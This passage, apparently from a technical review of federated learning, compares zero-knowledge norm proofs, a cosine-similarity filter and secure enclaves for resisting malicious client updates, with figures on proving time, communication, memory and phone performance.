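| C | (−3, 4) | 32 | 1,024 | 0 |

The proof does not reveal which clients the aggregator excluded, or how many. This makes it harder for attackers to adjust their updates until they pass. The aggregator therefore also has to hide the number of accepted updates, m, when it computes the average. If a coordinate of the accepted updates adds up to S, it proves that the rounded average z satisfies

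−m ≤ 2 · (m · z − S) ≤ m

For m = 3 and S = 10, the correct z is 3, which gives −2. A false average of 4 would give 4, which is outside the range.

The aggregator can weight each accepted update by 1 / (1 − cosine) instead of taking a plain average. An update with a cosine of 0.9 has a weight of 10, and one with 0.98 has a weight of 50. Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that the weighting adds little to the proving time, but they did not use it in their accuracy tests.

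### How well the rule resists attacks

The tests covered six attacks on three datasets (handwritten characters, artificial data and tweets), with 10% to 40% of clients malicious. On average, accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than in ordinary training without an attack. The average loss was 2.8 points for the median and 1.8 for an earlier rule by some of the same researchers, but that rule is much harder to prove. Three other methods for detecting malicious clients lost 10 to 22 points on average because each failed badly against at least one attack.

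The comparison with the median is closer than the ranking suggests, since the median did better on two of the three datasets. All six attacks were untargeted, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors. None was aimed specifically at this rule's public threshold.

The rule also has a weakness that these attacks did not exploit. It checks only an update's direction and then restores its original length, which the proofs limit only enough to prevent wrap-around. An update with a cosine of 0.9 can have a harmful component of up to 44% of its length. If such an update is 30 times as long as an honest one and is one of ten that the aggregator accepts, it can move the average in the harmful direction by 1.3 times the length of an honest update. Each client already commits to its update's original length, so one more range proof per client could enforce a tighter bound.

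### Proof sizes, times and the median

Lesaignoux and colleagues report that their prototype generated and verified proofs within minutes, and that the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. However, the prototype's scale was probably modest. To prevent wrap-around, d coordinates and N clients have to satisfy

d² · N² · 2^(8λ) < q/2

where λ is the precision in bits and q is the size of the group. The prototype uses a 224-bit group and λ = 23, which allows about 740,000 coordinates across all clients. With 100 clients, that is a model with 7,400 parameters.

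For larger models, the researchers estimated the times on a large cloud server with a 256-bit group:

| Parameters | Clients | Proving | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s |

The 147-second estimate may be too low. Ten times as many parameters should take nearly ten times as long to prove, but the estimate rises by only a third. The published commitments would also take up 3.2 GB per round with a million parameters, 100 clients and 32 bytes per commitment.

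The aggregator could use much shorter vector commitments if it published the reference, but publishing it would reveal more about the clients' updates. The aggregator could also simplify the proof by revealing which clients it excluded.

A median is much harder to prove because it requires separate comparisons for every parameter. To prove that 4 is the median of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, the aggregator must show that at least three numbers are no larger than 4 and at least three are no smaller. For a million parameters and 100 clients, this takes about 100 million comparisons between hidden numbers. The cosine rule needs only one threshold decision per client, plus a short proof for each parameter that the average is correctly rounded.

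Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours, needs the distance between every pair of updates. There are 4,950 pairs with 100 clients and 499,500 with 1,000. Each distance is computed over all the parameters. The aggregator then has to prove which distances are smallest without revealing their order.

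## What norm proofs cost the client device

The aggregator can generate its proofs on a large server, but each client has to generate a norm proof on its own device. Researchers have mostly measured the client's work on cloud machines and laptops. The table gives the main results for one client in one aggregation.

| System and bound | Coordinates | Clients | Hardware | Time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
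| RoFL, L2 | 262,144 | any | cloud, 16 virtual processors | 157 s | 75 MB |
| RoFL, L2 | 262,144 | any | cloud, 2 virtual processors | 514 s | 75 MB |
| ACORN-detect, L-infinity | 262,144 | 500 | laptop, one thread | 76 s | 0.84 MB |
| ACORN-detect, L-infinity | 1,048,576 | 500 | laptop, one thread | 296 s | 3.4 MB |
| EIFFeL, L2 | 10,000 | 100 | laptop processor, one thread | 161 s | 1,250 MB |
| RiseFL, L2 | 1 million | 100 | laptop processor, one thread | 79 s | 31 MB |
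| Armadillo, both bounds | 16,384 | any | 2.4 GHz processor, one thread | 18 s | about 0.5 MB (calculated) |
| PINE, L2 | 1 million | up to millions | not stated | not stated | 8 MB |

"Any" means the measured work hardly depends on the number of clients. The RoFL results come from Lycklama and colleagues, who also tested the L-infinity bound. Proving that bound took 154 and 477 seconds on the two machines, almost as long as the L2 bound, but needed only 51 MB. Agreeing on masks with 100 clients adds just 24 milliseconds and 9 KB.

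Bell and colleagues put ACORN-detect's communication overhead at roughly 0.1 times that of secure aggregation without proofs. In one comparison with 1,000 clients and 262,144 coordinates, the proofs increased the client's communication from 1,030 KB to 1,032 KB. ACORN-robust, which can exclude cheaters, needs more communication. The estimate is 1.35 MB if up to 5% of clients are malicious and another 5% drop out, and 14 MB if both shares are 33%.

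Ma and colleagues report Armadillo's client times but not its communication in megabytes. The figure in the table follows from their encryption, which turns each coordinate into a 253-bit number, so a million coordinates would take about 32 MB, nearly ten times as much as in ACORN. The L-infinity proof takes 14 of the 18 seconds, and the L2 proof takes 1.3. A client that serves as a helper also has to decrypt other clients' shares, which takes 0.6 seconds with 500 clients and 2.4 seconds with 2,000.

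Rothblum and colleagues report only that proving and verifying in PINE are one to two orders of magnitude faster than in earlier work. PINE clients calculate with numbers of about 64 bits and don't have to raise group elements to large powers, so their proofs should be fast. But without a time in seconds, PINE's speed can't be compared with that of RoFL or ACORN on the same device.

### Comparisons on one machine

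Zhu and colleagues ran four of the systems on the same machine, with 100 clients (10 of them malicious) and 16-bit coordinates. The table shows the client's total time for updates of different lengths and the communication per client for the longest update.

| System | 1,000 coordinates | 10,000 | 100,000 | Communication at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 16 s | 161 s | 1,536 s | 12,500 MB |
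| RoFL | 4.5 s | 47 s | 502 s | 37 MB |
| ACORN | 2.6 s | 25 s | 261 s | 0.3 MB |
| RiseFL | 1.6 s | 2.3 s | 9.3 s | 3.5 MB |

RiseFL's advantage grows with the length of the update because the client needs only about a thousand range proofs regardless of length. For an update with a million coordinates, the client spends 48 seconds computing the commitments and 31 seconds on the proof. Faster range proofs would therefore help RiseFL much less than they would help RoFL.

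RiseFL's 28-fold lead over ACORN at 100,000 coordinates is probably exaggerated. ACORN took 2.6 milliseconds per coordinate in this test, about nine times as long as Bell and colleagues measured with their own program, which ran on a newer processor and used instructions that handle several numbers at once. RiseFL is less than four times as fast as ACORN at a million coordinates when we compare each team's own measurements. A better-optimised version of RiseFL might widen the gap again.

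The choice between RiseFL and ACORN also depends on the client's connection speed. For a million coordinates, RiseFL saves about 217 seconds of computing but needs about 27 MB more communication. At an upload speed of one megabit per second, sending the extra data takes about as long as the computing time saved, so RiseFL finishes sooner only on faster connections.

EIFFeL's figures vary even more. For 1,000 coordinates and 100 clients, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report 1.3 seconds per client, while Zhu and colleagues report 16 seconds in their test. For 10,000 coordinates, Zhu and colleagues also report about 13 times the 94 MB of communication mentioned earlier.

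One likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues wrote their own version of EIFFeL, in which clients share every bit of every coordinate to prevent wrap-around. With 16-bit coordinates, clients have about 16 times as much data to share. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also let clients skip some checks on each other's shares, which makes their version 2.3 times as fast.

In either version, most of the work comes from checking other clients. At 100,000 coordinates, these checks took 1,070 of the 1,536 seconds. If the proportion of malicious clients stays the same, doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples each client's work, so EIFFeL suits small groups with short updates.

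### Phones, memory and energy

The main measurement on a real phone comes from Bell and colleagues, who ran ACORN's client on a Pixel 6 Pro. The phone was three times slower than the laptop on average. It took 8.2 seconds to generate the proof for 8,192 16-bit coordinates, compared with 2.3 seconds on the laptop, and 2.1 seconds to commit to 131,072 coordinates, compared with 1.1.

With a threefold slowdown, the Pixel 6 Pro would need about 4 minutes for 262,144 coordinates and 15 minutes for a million. It was an expensive phone when Google released it in 2021, so many cheaper phones would take longer.

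The weaker machine in the RoFL tests was meant to represent a constrained device, but it was a cloud server. Lycklama and colleagues list it with 2 GB of memory, so a RoFL client with 262,144 parameters can work within that limit.

For each coordinate, ACORN's proof uses eight public group elements and eight secret numbers, each 32 bytes long. A program that keeps all of them in memory therefore needs at least 512 bytes per coordinate, or about 0.5 GB for a million coordinates. Actual use is probably higher, because programs often store group elements in a larger form to speed up calculations.

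Zhu and colleagues report that RoFL, ACORN and EIFFeL all ran out of memory at a million coordinates on a machine with 16 GB. But Bell and colleagues ran an ACORN client with slightly more than a million coordinates on a 16 GB laptop, so the client doesn't need more than 16 GB at that size. Their server program ran out of memory when it verified the proofs of 500 clients with 524,288 or more coordinates each.

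The studies measure time and communication but not battery use. As a rough estimate, a phone that draws 3 watts during a 15-minute proof would use 0.75 watt-hours, about 4% of a 19 watt-hour battery, not counting training and data transmission.

### Proofs compared with local training

How much a proof prolongs a training round depends mainly on how long the client trains. Bell and colleagues measured the client's time per round, including local training and secure aggregation, on a laptop for four models. The first three models classify images, and the fourth predicts text by Shakespeare.

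| Task | Parameters | Without proof | With L2 proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19,000 | 1.2 s | 6.7 s | 5.5-fold |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 62,000 | 0.9 s | 18.8 s | 21-fold |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 273,000 | 20.9 s | 100 s | 4.8-fold |
| Shakespeare | 818,000 | 285 s | 520 s | 1.8-fold |

The increases range from 1.8-fold to 21-fold, but the proof adds about 0.29 milliseconds per parameter in every case. The small CIFAR-10 network has the largest increase because its training takes less than a second. The Shakespeare model has the longest proof but the smallest increase because each client trains on 69,440 examples per round. Extra local training can therefore lower the relative increase without reducing the device's work.

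### Larger models

RoFL's measurements imply that proving an L2 bound takes about 0.6 milliseconds per parameter on the stronger machine and requires uploading about 286 bytes per parameter. For a million parameters, the proof would take 10 minutes on that machine and 33 minutes on the weaker one, and the upload would be 286 MB.

The table applies the same linear extrapolation to three model sizes. The small model is the Shakespeare network. The adapter has 4.2 million parameters, the size of rank-8 LoRA adapters for 64 square weight matrices with 4,096 rows each.

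| | Small model, 818,000 | Adapter, 4.2 million | Full model, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, stronger machine | 8 min | 42 min | 7 days |
| RoFL, weaker machine | 27 min | 2.3 hours | 23 days |
| RoFL, upload | 234 MB | 1.2 GB | 286 GB |
| ACORN, laptop | 4 min | 20 min | 3.3 days |
| ACORN, phone | 12 min | 1 hour | 10 days |
| ACORN, upload | 2.7 MB | 14 MB | 3.2 GB |
| RiseFL, laptop processor | 1 min | 6 min | 22 hours |
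| RiseFL, communication | 25 MB | 130 MB | 31 GB |

For the small model, the ACORN estimate is close to the 235 seconds that the L2 proof added in the direct measurement above. The estimates for a billion parameters are much less certain. At 512 bytes per coordinate, an ACORN client would need at least 512 GB of memory, so a laptop or phone could not generate the proof this way.

Norm proofs for an update to a full language model are therefore unrealistic on client devices. Ma and colleagues explicitly exclude such models because they consider federated training of them generally impractical. A hospital's computer could prove a norm bound on an adapter update, though these bounds have the weaknesses described earlier.

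These times apply to a single round. If the server picks 100 of 10 million phones each round, a given phone has only about a 10% chance of taking part during 10,000 rounds. The phone's main constraint is therefore finishing one proof before the server stops waiting.

Proving time adds up for a hospital that takes part in every round. With ACORN and the adapter in the table, a laptop would need about a week for 500 rounds, just to compute the proofs. A server with many processors could do this faster.

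### Reducing the work

RoFL has the two shortcuts described earlier, subspace training for the L2 bound and random checking for the L-infinity bound. The table shows how many times longer a training round took than with secure aggregation alone.

| Task | L2, full | L2, subspace | L-infinity, full | L-infinity, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 63 | 13 | 58 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 153 | 29 | 137 | 21 |
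| CIFAR-10, large network | 106* | 10 | 104* | 6 |
| Shakespeare | 6* | not tested | 6* | 1.3 |

Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the values marked with an asterisk. All the factors cover the whole round, including the server's verification, and 12 simulated clients shared each machine, so the factors do not directly measure how much longer a single device has to work.

Subspace training reduces the device's work by shortening the update. For the large CIFAR-10 network, at 0.6 milliseconds and 286 bytes per coordinate, it reduces proving time from 164 seconds to 24 and the upload from 78 MB to 11 MB.

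That is a 6.8-fold saving, while the table shows a larger drop, from 106-fold to 10-fold. The difference may be partly due to the 106 being an extrapolation.

The method lowered accuracy by three percentage points on that network, and by two points each on the small CIFAR-10 network and MNIST. The method should also work with ACORN, which can prove an L2 bound too. At the speeds measured above, the shortened CIFAR-10 update of 40,000 coordinates would take a Pixel 6 Pro about 35 seconds.

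Random checking makes proving 6 to 17 times faster without changing accuracy, but it hardly reduces the upload, because the client still has to commit to every coordinate.

ACORN's lattice-based masks slow down proof generation because they require additional proofs that their random errors are small. For 65,536 coordinates, generating the proofs took 26 seconds with lattice masks and 19 seconds with standard ones. Lattice masks do speed up ordinary secure aggregation, where they reduce masking time for a million coordinates from 1.06 to 0.13 seconds.

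### Verifying during the next round

Clients also have to wait for the server to verify their proofs. A RoFL server takes 19 to 20 seconds per client for 262,144 parameters, so one machine would need about 16 minutes for 48 clients. Verifying the proofs during the next training round avoids some of this delay.

The speedup for the Shakespeare model was 18%, about half that for the large CIFAR-10 network. The clients took longer to train and generate new proofs than the server took to verify the old ones, so verification added no delay.

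However, the client's proving time stays the same. If an old proof turns out to be invalid, clients have also wasted the computing time and energy they used for the new round.

ACORN needs less verification time because the server can check many proofs together. For 262,144 coordinates, the laptop verified the proofs of 500 clients in 131 seconds, or about a quarter of a second each. Zhu and colleagues caution that batching works well only when few clients are malicious. A single invalid proof makes the whole batch fail, and the server then has to check smaller batches to find it.

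### What large deployments use

Bell and colleagues cite Google's prediction of text selections, along with the predictive typing mentioned earlier, as large deployments of single-server secure aggregation. They say that an aggregation needs at least 100 to 10,000 clients, depending on the application, and that many of these have limited bandwidth and unreliable connections. They add that bandwidth is often a deciding factor in practice, for downloads as well as uploads. This favours ACORN over RoFL even where the two need similar computing times.

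Rothblum and colleagues at Apple, who developed PINE, also focus on the client's communication. They note that many systems of this type receive a single message from each anonymous client, which rules out a lengthy setup beforehand. They do not describe a deployment of PINE itself.

The use of a second, independent server is disputed. Lycklama and colleagues say that companies told them they had struggled to arrange one, even with an external non-profit organisation. This account is second-hand and names no companies, but it helps explain why single-server designs remain attractive even though they give clients more work.

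Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, can replace norm proofs. Rizzini and colleagues write that many kinds of device now include enclaves and that developers often choose them as a pragmatic alternative to cryptographic proofs.

An enclave could enforce a norm bound as follows:

1. The server loads the aggregation program into the enclave, which generates an encryption key.
2. The processor signs a report that contains a fingerprint of the program, the enclave's public key and a random number from the client.
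3. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
4. The client encrypts its update so that only the enclave can read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the update, computes its length, discards it if it is too long, and releases only the sum of the accepted updates.

The client then only has to check a signature and encrypt the update. With 16-bit coordinates, a million parameters take about 2 MB, less than the 3.4 MB in ACORN. The enclave computes the squared length with a million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a few milliseconds. The same program could also compare updates with one another or compute a median, since it has access to the unencrypted updates.

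In return, clients must trust the hardware. Rizzini and colleagues warn that attacks on processor designs often weaken the protection enclaves provide. An attacker who breaks into the enclave could read every update it receives.

It is harder to establish whether enclaves have replaced norm proofs in particular products. Rizzini and colleagues describe how widely the hardware is available and why developers choose it, but they surveyed research systems, so their work does not show what each company runs. The papers by Google and Apple researchers show interest in more efficient norm proofs, but they do not show that either company requires them from its users' devices.
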